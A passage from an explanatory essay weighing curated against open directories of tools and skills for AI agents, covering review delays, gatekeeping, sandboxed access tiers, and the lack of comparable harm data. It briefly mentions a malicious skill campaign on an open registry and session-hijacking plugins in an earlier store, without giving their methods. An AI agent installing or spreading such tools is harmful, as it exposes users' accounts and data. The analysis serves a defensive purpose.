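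Supporters of open registries reasonably object that a curated directory gives its owner, who may sell competing products, power over everyone who writes tools. If a few companies run the directories that most agents use, a rejected author has few other ways to reach users. The owner can also cite safety as a pretext for rejecting a rival tool, and outsiders will find it hard to tell.

Small authors would suffer most. A reviewer has more reason to spend two hours on a connector that a million people will use than on a tool for an accounting package with three hundred customers. Those customers will instead get the tool from a stranger's web page, where nobody checks anything.

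Review also delays fixes. If each update waited ten days for approval, the average fix in SpellSmith's collection of vulnerabilities would take 47 days instead of 37, giving attackers about a quarter more time to exploit the flaw. A directory can reduce this delay by reviewing security fixes first.

Openness also helps security, because anyone can audit an open registry. Koi could examine every skill on ClawHub without asking permission, and it found ClawHavoc within days of the first uploads. Such an audit would be much harder for outsiders in a directory that keeps code private or lists mostly remote tools, so users would depend on the directory's owner to find and disclose such a campaign.

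A directory could accept nearly every tool and use review to decide how much access each one gets by default. A reviewed invoice tool might connect to the accounting service after one approval, while an unreviewed one would run in a strict sandbox and reach only the network addresses the user had individually approved. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for ACE, which could rank tools from trusted publishers above unverified ones. Tying access to review would keep the registry open to the programmer and her three hundred potential users. It would also give her a reason to seek a review, which the market otherwise doesn't.

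We can't yet tell from public data how much safer curation makes people. The 2026 audits of skills covered open registries and sites that collect skills from GitHub, so they provide no rate for a curated directory to compare with ClawHub's. Earlier stores provide only limited evidence. Iqbal and colleagues found six session-hijacking plugins in OpenAI's 2023 store, which shows that a small store can still list tools with serious problems, but nobody counted victims.

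A fair comparison would measure harm per thousand installations, because a curated directory with few listings can have many more users per listing. It would also compare tools with similar access, since a thief gains more from an email connector than from a weather tool. The companies that run the directories and the hosts are in the best position to collect these figures. They could publish how many tools they rejected, how many they removed after approval, and how many people had installed the removed tools by then.
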